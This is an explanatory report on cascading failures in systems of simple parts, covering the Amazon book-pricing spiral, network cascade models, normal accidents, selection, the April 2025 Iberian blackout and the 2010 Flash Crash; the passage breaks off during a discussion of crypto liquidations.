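# Whether feedback-driven system failures can be dangerous without any intelligence in the components

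## What feedback, intelligence and selection mean here

A feedback-driven failure is a breakdown in which the parts of a system amplify one another's disturbances until a small fault or an ordinary decision grows into a large harm. Power grids, financial markets and computer networks sometimes fail this way, usually without anyone intending it. People disagree about how dangerous such failures can be. Some think networks of simple parts could cause a catastrophe by themselves, especially if selection works on them as it does on living things. Others think a catastrophe requires an intelligent agent somewhere in the system. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by feedback, intelligence and selection, and one small, harmless case is enough to clarify a good part of it.

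In April 2011, a seller on Amazon was asking $23,698,655.93 for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 classic of developmental biology. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had found the listing because his laboratory wanted an extra copy, and he checked the price daily. He recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that two shops, profnath and bordeebook, each used a program to price the new copy they were offering. Once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

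Neither rule is foolish by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to price it slightly below the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers, and charged more to cover buying the book elsewhere if someone ordered it. Neither program checked whether the resulting price was reasonable.

Together, the two rules multiply the price by 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.268, in each full cycle. Ten daily cycles multiply it by about 10.8. Starting from the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen noted on his second day of watching, eight more cycles at this rate give a price within $50 of the actual peak, which came on April 18. Then a person noticed (at profnath, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011)). On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, still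 1.27059 times profnath's.

### Feedback and loop gain

Positive feedback, a loop in which a change causes further change in the same direction, drove the price up. In negative feedback, a change sets off an effect that pushes back against it. Millers have used the centrifugal governor, a negative feedback device, since the seventeenth century to hold millstones at a steady distance from each other. "Positive" and "negative" describe the direction of the effect, not whether it is good or bad.

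The number to watch is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. For the book it was 1.268. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, works out what happens at lower values, with the climate as his example. A doubling of carbon dioxide would by itself warm the planet by about 1.2 to 1.3°C, but warming tends to put more water vapour into the air, and the vapour adds to the warming. Suppose that each degree of warming brings back a further g degrees. The first degree then causes g more, which causes g² more, and so on, and the series 1 + g + g² + … adds up to 1/(1 − g), provided that g is below 1. (Roe calls g the "feedback factor" and keeps the word "gain" for the total.)

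With g at 0.5 the total effect is twice the original shock, at 0.9 it is ten times, and at 0.99 a hundred times. So a system can have strong positive feedback and never run away while g stays below 1, and Roe calls the opposite belief a common misconception. But small increases in g are dangerous when it is already close to 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 may look like a minor adjustment to the parts, but it multiplies the total effect by ten. Recovery also slows down. At a gain of 0.5 a one-off disturbance shrinks by half in one trip round the loop, while at 0.99 halving it takes 69 trips.

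At exactly 1 the formula gives no answer, because each trip around the loop returns the whole disturbance. For example, some Amazon sellers use software that keeps their price $1 below a rival's, according to a Financial Times report that Hern (2012) quotes in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*. If two rivals both did this, their prices would fall by $2 a cycle until they hit a floor or somebody stepped in. Above 1 the growth compounds, as it did for the book. In real systems some other process eventually takes over, and Roe notes that the simple equations break down at this point because they leave that process out.

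When several loops act on the same quantity, their loop gains add up but their total effects do not. In Roe's example, one loop alone would increase a shock by half (a gain of 1/3) and another alone would double it (a gain of 1/2). Together they have a gain of 5/6 and make the shock six times as large, which an engineer who tested each loop separately would not have seen.

Negative feedback does not always stabilise a system. A correction takes time to travel round the loop, and a system that corrects hard and late can overshoot by more than the original error, as when someone keeps turning a slow shower tap too far between cold and hot. The swings then grow exponentially, as LibreTexts' *The Stability Problem* explains, until something in the system limits them.

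### How the links decide the reach of a failure

Two booksellers form a single loop, but in a power grid or a banking system a failure can travel along thousands of paths, and how far it gets depends on which parts connect to which. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, reduced this to one rule. Each node in a network fails permanently once the failed share of its neighbours reaches that node's threshold. *The non-linear impact of data handling on network diffusion models* gives the example of a power station that goes down when half of the neighbouring stations are down, and credits the idea to the sociologist Mark Granovetter.

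If a node fails once at least 18% of its neighbours have failed, one failed neighbour is enough to make a node with five neighbours fail (20%), but not a node with six (about 17%). Watts calls a node "vulnerable" if a single failed neighbour can make it fail and "stable" if not. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure makes the next more likely. Watts argued that one small failure can start a very large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a cluster that extends across the whole network.

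His condition for this is another form of the loop-gain rule. It involves following a random link to a node and counting the node's other links if it is vulnerable, or zero if it is stable. A failure can keep spreading if this count averages more than one, but dies out nearby if the average is less than one.

The average can be low because the network has too few links or because it has too many. With fewer than about one link per node, the network breaks into fragments and a failure cannot spread far. When nodes have many links, one failed neighbour is too small a share of a node's neighbours to make it fail. Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* attributes this to the nodes' many connections to stable neighbours. In Watts's simulations with a threshold of 0.18, large cascades appeared only when nodes had between roughly one and six neighbours on average. So adding links to a sparse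 network makes it more dangerous at first, then safer once it is dense enough.

Watts ran 1,000 trials just inside the upper limit, on networks of 1,000 nodes with slightly more than six links each. All but one of the shocks died out. The remaining shock brought down the entire system, although nothing beforehand distinguished it from the others. It could spread that far because the failure of the vulnerable cluster left stable nodes with several failed neighbours at once. A long record of surviving small faults is therefore weak evidence that a network like this is safe.

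The distribution of links matters as well as their number. In the model, networks with a few heavily connected hubs withstood random shocks better than networks with evenly spread links, but a shock that struck a hub was much more likely than average to start a large cascade. Mixed thresholds made both kinds of network more vulnerable.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to real systems. Watts chose random networks because the mathematics is tractable, and said they are not very realistic. He also had no data on the sizes of real cascades to test his predictions. *On Watts’ Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (Hurd and Gleeson, 2012) later brought the model closer to one kind of real system, failures that spread between financial institutions, by letting the strength of the links vary. The model is best read as a proof that very simple parts can produce rare, system-wide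 collapse, and as a guide to what to look for.

### Tight coupling and normal accidents

Tight coupling is dependence between parts so direct and fast that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow put the term at the centre of his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow explains that in a tightly coupled system the process can't be delayed, its steps have to come in a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

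Perrow's other ingredient is complexity, meaning that parts can interact in ways the designers did not plan and the operators can't quickly understand. A system may have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand. When part of it gives way, people can see why but can't stop the rest from following. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can fill in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a mistaken decision. Perrow worried about systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, where two or more small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw and develop faster than the operators can understand them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are common.

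The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together they produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection, which made matters worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

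Critics accept Perrow's diagnosis more readily than his conclusion that society should abandon some systems, or scale them back sharply, unless engineers could redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this conclusion too pessimistic. In their reading, Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity and sometimes backfires. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

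The same three writers add that an accident can happen when no component has failed. The book price is an example, because both pricing programs did what their owners had set them to do.

Perrow supplied some of the best evidence against a gloomy reading of his book. He classed none of the famous disasters that came after it (Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill) as a normal accident, because in each, people had made large and avoidable mistakes. He also stressed that many conditions must coincide for an accident to become a catastrophe. After the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by his figures, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential, but none met the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly. Computers around the world still had many date faults when the year 2000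 arrived, but the failures that occurred stayed isolated. Perrow credited the enormous repair effort, but he also concluded that the world is less tightly coupled than many people, apparently including him, had thought.

### Three meanings of "no intelligence"

In this report, intelligence means choosing actions by predicting their effects on a goal. Under this definition, the claim that a failure involved no intelligence can mean quite different things, and people arguing about such failures often shift from one meaning to another.

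Most literally, "without any intelligence" means that the components follow fixed rules. Profnath's program multiplied a number by 0.9983 and predicted nothing. A node in Watts's model is just as simple.

In a weaker sense, "without any intelligence" means that the components learn from results but have no model of the harm they cause. A program that finds profitable prices by trial and error may fit this description, since it adjusts to its own profits and has no representation of the customers who pay more.

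In the weakest sense of "without any intelligence", the components are intelligent, often highly so, but none of them aims at the harm. The operators at Three Mile Island were thinking hard about how to keep the reactor safe. In Perrow's purest type of accident, "no one did anything seriously wrong", and that includes the designers and managers.

Evidence for danger under one meaning of intelligence may not count under another. A banking panic that ruins a country is evidence that harm needs no intention, but not that mindless parts could have done the same, since bankers have to be clever to build a banking system. Even the book case involved intelligence, because two people picked the multipliers.

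Watts's model complicates this because its nodes could be power stations or people deciding whether to adopt a fad. The mathematics is the same for both, since the model records only when a node switches, not why. When people simply copy their neighbours, their intelligence doesn't affect how far the cascade spreads. It does when they use it to break the pattern, as the person who looked at a $23.7 million price tag did. A system can therefore lack intelligence in whatever drives the harm or in whatever might have stopped it.

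### Selection

Selection is change in a population that occurs because some variants last longer or leave more copies than others and pass on their traits. Unlike feedback, which amplifies what is already there, selection can produce something new, which is why arguments about systems without a designer rely on it so heavily.

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives three conditions for natural selection. They are variation (members of the population differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents in whatever made the parents succeed) and differential success (some variants survive or reproduce at higher rates than others). While all three hold, the population will change. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary.

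The list does not require genes, scarcity, organisms or intelligence. Lewontin says that cultural inheritance would serve in place of genes. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat are still under selection if one divides faster. As an example without organisms or intelligence, Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a strand of RNA in a test tube with the raw materials and the enzyme needed to copy it. Copying errors produced variants, and those that were copied faster took over. When a chemical that hinders copying was present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, an hour of unchecked growth would put the mutant ahead by a factor of about 40,000. Without the chemical the two did equally well, so resistance was an advantage only when the chemical was present.

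The rise of the book price was not selection under these conditions, because the two pricing rules differed but neither was copied. If Amazon sellers had begun to copy the rules of the shops that made the most money and drop the rest, all three conditions would have held. Pricing rules would then have evolved without any program or seller understanding why the surviving rules worked.

Anyone who claims that selection shapes a network has to say whether it acts on the network's members or on networks as units. In the latter case, they also have to show that networks vary, leave descendants and pass on their traits. Lewontin saw no reason in principle why selection could not act on whole populations or communities, but he warned that biologists had accepted selection on units other than the individual organism with very little evidence. The level also matters because selection at different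 levels can have opposing effects. In one mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle inside the cell crowds out the normal one, yet a mould that carries only the abnormal particle dies.

### What to ask of each case

Four questions help distinguish a danger from a nuisance. They apply to blackouts and market crashes as well as to populations of programs.

The harm in the book's case was close to nothing. Used copies were on sale from $35.54, at least when Eisen first looked at the new ones. We can infer from a gain above 1 that a disturbance will grow, but not how large it will get or whether anyone depends on the quantity that is growing.

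A feedback-driven failure sometimes stops because a person, or a safeguard that a person designed, stops it. It can also be self-limiting, which means that it stops because it uses up or destroys what it runs on. The difference matters when considering worse cases, because a failure that stops only when a person steps in could have gone further if nobody had been watching.

Failures differ in whether they outlast their trigger. Some end once the original fault is gone, but others continue because a feedback loop sustains them, and repairing the fault does not stop those. Bordeebook's program was still multiplying profnath's price by 1.27 after the price had come down. If profnath had reset its price but left its own rule running, the price would have started climbing again from $134.97 and returned to $23.7 million in about 51 days.

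The pricing programs did not adapt to countermeasures, and one manual change was enough to end the spiral. The RNA in Spiegelman's test tube did adapt, though it had no more foresight than the programs. Such adaptation makes a failure much harder to contain, because a remedy that works at first may select for variants that resist it. Adaptation is also relevant to the disputed claim that a whole network can behave like an agent, pursuing a goal that survives the replacement of its members. It would not settle that claim, since a population of molecules can become resistant to a poison without anything in the test tube having a goal.

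## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The relays that protect a power plant against high voltage are about as simple as the two pricing programs on Amazon. Each one measures a voltage and disconnects ("trips") the plant if the voltage stays above a fixed limit for a set time. On 28 April 2025, shortly after half past twelve, a chain of such trips brought down the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

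ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up an expert panel, which published a factual report in October 2025 and its final report in March 2026. In ENTSO-E's press slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel calls the blackout the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400,000 volts (400 kV). Operators try to keep the voltage near that level, because machines work badly when it is too low and insulation can break down when it is too high.

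The voltage and current in a grid swing back and forth 50 times a second. In a kettle they swing in step, and all the energy that arrives turns into heat. Motors, transformers and power lines also store some energy in magnetic and electric fields and return it a moment later. Engineers call this exchange reactive power and measure it in megavars (MVAr), while they measure active power, which does useful work, in megawatts (MW). Reactive power mattered in the blackout because equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage.

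*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains that a live transmission line produces reactive power at a rate that depends on its voltage, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. At half the current, the line absorbs a quarter as much reactive power but, at the same voltage, produces as much as before. A nearly idle line is therefore a net source of reactive power and raises the voltage. Spain's 400 kV grid is very lightly loaded because so much solar power comes from within each region, according to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry.

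Spain could hold the voltage down with large coils called shunt reactors, which operators connect by hand, and with power plants that absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises. But most of its renewable plants did not respond to the voltage, because they ran at a "fixed power factor", which kept their reactive power in a constant ratio to their active power. EPRI notes that Spain had required voltage-control capability for many years but had not used it. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant that absorbs reactive power takes in about 20 MVAr for every 100 MW it generates. When its output falls, its absorption falls too, even if the grid needs more.

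### The last 84 seconds

Between 12:03 and 12:22, two episodes of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth between regions, disturbed the grid. Operators in Spain and France damped them by cutting Spain's exports, reconnecting lines and changing how a direct-current link to France operated. These measures also raised the voltage, because more lines now shared less power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pushed the voltage low. At 12:32 the oscillations were over and the voltage on the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV, the normal upper limit in most of Europe.

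Power Magazine and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* give the sequence that the panel reconstructed:

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
| | Small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| | Local networks draw more from the main grid | about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off several plants | 355 MW |
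| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and then France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | |

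By 12:33:18 Spain had lost more than 2.5 GW of generation, equal to about a tenth of its demand. Portugal had lost none, but both grids were down six seconds later.

The voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times its nominal level for 16 seconds. This did not count as a voltage violation on the official European incident scale, which requires more than 30 seconds, according to the section of the final report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

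### How each trip raised the voltage

The plants behind the Granada transformer were supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power when the relay disconnected them. Losing both at once pushed the already rising voltage higher, closer to the trip settings of other relays. When one of those relays tripped, the grid lost the reactive power absorption of that plant too.

Each trip also removed active power from the lines that had carried it, and lines carrying less power absorb less reactive power. Rooftop solar added another loop. When the voltage is high, some household inverters switch off and many appliances draw more power, so local networks take more from the main grid. In parts of Spain, according to ENTSO-E's slides, this left the main lines with less to carry. All these loops act on the same voltage, so their gains add, as in Roe's climate example.

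Albustami and Taha give a formula for whether one trip sets off another relay immediately, before any control can respond:

$$K = \frac{S \times Q}{n \times h}$$

Q is the reactive absorption lost in the first trip, and S is how strongly that loss raises the grid voltage near the second plant. The ratio of the transformer between the grid and the second plant's relay is n, and h is the margin between the relay's voltage and its setting. If K reaches 1, the second relay starts to operate. Since h is in the denominator, a plant with a tenth of the margin has ten times the K for the same disturbance. Each trip also shrinks the margins, so a plant that withstands the first trip may disconnect after the fourth, like the "stable" nodes in Watts's model that fail once several neighbours have failed.

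The evidence for the loop is weaker at the start of the cascade than at the end. The first trip near Badajoz came 19 seconds after the Granada trip, and the factual report gave no cause for the Badajoz trips or for most of those in the next two seconds. The 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV when Granada tripped and at 435.4 kV when Badajoz did, but the readings come from different places, and the second may already include the effect of the Badajoz trip. Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism in a simulated grid with 2,000 nodes, which supports the physics but does not reconstruct the events of that afternoon.

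### Rules that protect a plant and endanger the grid

A relay protects the equipment behind it. The plant's owner loses some sales if the relay disconnects too early, but can lose a transformer if it disconnects too late. The relay works without any information about the rest of the grid.

A relay may not measure the voltage that the grid operator watches. The Granada relay measured the 220 kV side of the transformer, and it tripped although the 400 kV side was still within the normal range. Some transformers can change their ratio to compensate, but they typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step, so when the grid voltage rises quickly, the voltage on the relay's side rises with it.

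A relay that waits before acting gives the voltage time to fall again. Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) tested this in *The Race between Protection and Control*, using four simulated grids whose plants had deliberately small margins. They examined 549 cases in which an event pushed a relay past its setting. When the relays waited one second, 255 cases needed no intervention because the voltage dropped back by itself. When the relays acted within 20 milliseconds, faster than any control in the model could respond, each grid had between 6 and 15 cases that only measures taken in advance could have prevented.

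In one of their runs, a block of customers disconnected, which raised the voltage at one plant's relay above the relay's setting. The relay tripped after 0.16 seconds, and nine more plants then tripped. When the controls at the power plants quickly absorbed an extra 48 MVAr, the relay reset 28 milliseconds before its timer ran out and nothing tripped. That result depends on the relay resetting as soon as the voltage falls below its setting. If the voltage has to fall a further 2% before the relay resets, the amount of fast control a grid needs can change as much as it does when the relay's delay changes.

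Spain's rules left almost no margin between normal operation and disconnection. They let the 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV for short periods but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when each plant entered service. Some plants could therefore disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach without breaking the rules.

Other generators did not follow the rules. The panel found that some had set their relays to trip below the required voltage, and that some relays acted instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. According to ENTSO-E's slides, "many" protection settings either diverged from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. It is harder to say which of the day's trips were improper. The Granada transformer disconnected when the main grid was about 17 kV below the lower of the two limits, but its relay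 was measuring a different voltage. If the 435.4 kV reading near Badajoz is right, a plant there that had to stay connected up to 435 kV was allowed to disconnect, but one that had to stay connected up to 440 kV was not.

Large consumers have similar protection. Albustami and colleagues mention that after a grid fault in July 2024, data centres' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand because the voltage had left its permitted band.

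### Why load shedding did not help

When a grid suddenly loses generation, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls below 50 cycles a second. Relays then cut off blocks of customers until demand matches supply again. Relays in Spain and Portugal began doing this at about 12:33:19, and the panel found that they worked as designed.

Engineers had designed load shedding, which disconnects customers, for a shortage of power. On 28 April high voltage caused the shortage, and disconnecting customers does not lower the voltage. It can raise it, because customers absorb reactive power and the lines supplying them absorb more when they carry more current. ENTSO-E's diagram of the causes includes the loss of absorption by both load and generators, and Albustami and Taha list the disconnection of customers and pumps among the causes of the voltage rise in the final minute. Load shedding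 can also disconnect a neighbourhood's solar panels along with its customers, which worsens the shortage. How much harm load shedding did that day is uncertain, since overvoltages were already widespread when it began.

Other familiar remedies would not have been enough either. In the panel's simulations, heavier rotating machinery, which slows changes in frequency, did not keep Spain and Portugal in step with Europe. Damián Cortinas of ENTSO-E said that doubling the capacity of the links to other countries would not have stopped the blackout (Reuters, *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, The Sun Malaysia). However, the simulations suggested that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

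### The harm

Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at about 04:00, but many customers waited longer for power. At 22:55, more than ten hours after the collapse, Spain had recovered 55% of its supply, according to the emergency-medicine paper *Blackout in Spain*. It had 99% of demand back by 07:00 and all of it by 11:00.

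The authorities attributed eight deaths to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four involved fires or fumes from the substitutes people used for light, heat or power. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) looked for deaths missing from this count by comparing actual deaths with the number their model predicted for an ordinary week. Spain had 167 more deaths than expected on the day of the blackout and the two days after (95% interval 28 to 300). Portugal had no clear excess.

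Over the full week, the Spanish estimate falls to 72, with an interval from −202 to 319. The two researchers suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days early. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had earlier used Spain's mortality monitoring system to estimate 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with an interval that includes zero (*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*). A Spanish toll of more than a hundred is therefore plausible, but far less certain than the eight deaths.

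The usual figure for the economic loss, €1.6 billion, comes from the Spanish employers' organisation CEOE and is best taken as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Bad planning or feedback?

The main parties blamed one another. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that the Spanish government's inquiry in June 2025 found errors at conventional power plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator. The operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), wanted plants with voltage-control obligations to meet them, and called for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent more "incorrect" disconnections. Aelec, the association of large generating companies, said that its members' plants had followed the rules and that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few of them to control the voltage.

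There is evidence against both the operator and the plants. A generator was reported unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it. The number of scheduled units that could control voltage was the lowest of 2025, according to EPRI. But several conventional generators that were running supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, the threshold in the rules. The panel did not declare them in breach, and the rules set no financial penalty or required speed of response. About 42% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was unconnected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect it.

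Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout also added to the argument about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* quotes Cortinas as saying at the launch of the final report that the problem was voltage control, not renewables. The two were hard to separate in Spain because most renewable plants took no part in controlling the voltage, but Spain could have chosen to run them differently.

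Planning determined how close the loop gain was to 1, and with better planning the Granada trip would probably have been a minor incident. But bad planning alone does not explain the size of the failure, which also depended on feedback. The trip removed 355 MW, about 1.4% of Spanish demand, and within half a minute the two countries had lost some 31,500 MW, nearly 90 times as much. People had built a system that made this multiplication possible, and it happened through the relays.

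The objection does limit what the case can prove about intelligence. The relays followed fixed rules, so the final cascade involved no intelligence. But the state of the grid at 12:32 depended on years of decisions by regulators and companies, and on operators who had just solved one problem in a way that made another worse. With more time, the operators might have stopped the cascade, but the grid was too tightly coupled. The final report concludes that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

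### How it ended

The overvoltage cascade stopped only when there were no power plants left to disconnect, but it did not bring down the rest of Europe's grid. When the Spanish grid fell out of step, relays disconnected the lines to France, which lost only about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear unit. Those relays also followed fixed rules, so the same kind of device that helped bring down the Spanish grid probably helped protect the French one.

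The blackout outlasted its trigger, continuing for hours after the high voltage had gone. Most power plants need outside electricity to start, so a grid that has shut down tends to stay down. Engineers restarted the system using hydroelectric plants that can start unaided and the lines to France and Morocco. Several local restarts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours.

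No part of the grid adapted during the collapse, and the grid as a whole did not act like an agent pursuing a goal. The relays did not change their settings in response to what the operators did, and relays that tripped early did not spread at the expense of those that tripped later. This makes the danger easier to remove than one that evolves, because a setting stays corrected once an engineer corrects it. The panel recommends that renewable plants control voltage, that reactors switch automatically, that Spain keep its grid below 420 kV, and that operators check the relays. All of this is possible with existing technology, but the recommendations are voluntary.

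## The Flash Crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. Nobody has found news that explains both movements. As in the Spanish grid, automatic systems drove the failure, but in the market they worked alongside people trying to predict what would happen next.

The staffs of two U.S. market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves expressed no view on the report. Its executive summary, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), traces the crash to the market for a single futures contract, the E-mini.

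### A sale paced by volume

A futures contract fixes the price today for a trade at a later date. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the seller gains on the contracts when the shares lose value.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion. Traders were already nervous about Greece's debts, and standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. The company used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual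 trading with several programs, some of which took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very often and hold little, probably bought the first contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:41 the high-frequency traders had built up about 3,300 contracts, and over the next few minutes they aggressively sold about 2,000 of them. The E-mini fell 3% in four minutes.

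Then other buyers became scarce, and high-frequency traders began passing contracts to one another. The joint report calls this a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Over about the same period, the price fell another 1.7% and offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

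### How volume fed the selling

Pacing a sale by volume usually makes sense because a busy market can absorb more. It fails when traders keep reselling the same contracts to each other, which raises volume without adding anyone who wants to keep them. In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the economist Donald Marron described how the selling raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

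A simplified calculation shows when such a loop would run away. Suppose that other traders pass on each contract the program sells m more times within a minute. The sale then adds 1 + m contracts to the volume, and the program responds by selling 9% of that number in the next minute. The loop gain is

$$g = 0.09 \times (1 + m)$$

If traders pass each contract on once, the gain is 0.18 and the extra selling soon dies out. The gain reaches 1 when they pass each contract on about ten times. Neither the program nor the traders passing contracts on would produce this result alone.

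The regulators' figures suggest that this loop was weaker in practice than the rule implies. High-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the total, so about 420,000 contracts changed hands. The program's 9 per cent target for those minutes alone was therefore about 38,000 contracts, but it had sold only about 35,000 since 2:32. It must have fallen behind its target while volume was surging.

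Other feedback loops pushed the price down at the same time. High-frequency traders sold what they had just bought, and the speed of the fall seems to have kept other buyers away. With few buyers left, each further sale moved the price more. A thin market raises the loop gain, just as a small voltage margin did in Spain.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where all E-minis trade, stopped trading for five seconds. It interrupts cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and trigger another sale. The safeguard stops trading when a cascade would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6% at that day's prices. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that traders can still place,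 change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trade goes through. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does at the start of each day.

During the pause, some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. The mutual fund's program kept running and sold the remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, at more than twice its earlier average rate, while prices were climbing rapidly. The crash ended while its trigger was still active, unlike the blackout in Spain, which lasted for hours after its trigger had gone.

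In the stock market, pauses were less helpful. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. Some suspected faulty data, and others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number withdrew from the market altogether. Each withdrawal was reasonable for the firm that made it, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. Some orders then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post only to meet a duty to quote, and a few shares traded at a penny or at $100,000.

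The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in particular shares, but brokers could send their orders elsewhere. CME Group, the futures exchange's owner, pointed out that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent on another venue about two minutes after New York had slowed trading in them, while the E-mini was already recovering. CME had an interest in this comparison, but its pause did cover the whole market for the E-mini contract, while New York's slowdown covered only one of several places to sell a share.

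The SEC and the exchanges responded with rules that pause trading in an individual stock after a large price move. CME continued to use short pauses. In December 2018, it paused equity futures several times for ten seconds each as they opened sharply lower, and told traders that this had prevented even harder falls, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). That may be right, but nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

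### A cascade without a market-wide pause

The crypto markets had no such pause on 10 October 2025, when President Trump threatened large new tariffs on Chinese goods and prices fell sharply. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $10 to hold $100 of a cryptocurrency loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange's software sells the holding before that happens. The sale lowers the price, which brings other traders' holdings to the point where the software sells them too.

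The loop gain here is the amount of forced selling that a 1% price fall triggers, multiplied by the percentage that each dollar of selling lowers the price. Both factors can rise during a crash, the first when many traders have similar limits and the second when buyers leave. Exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions within a day, according to a commonly cited count by the data firm CoinGlass.

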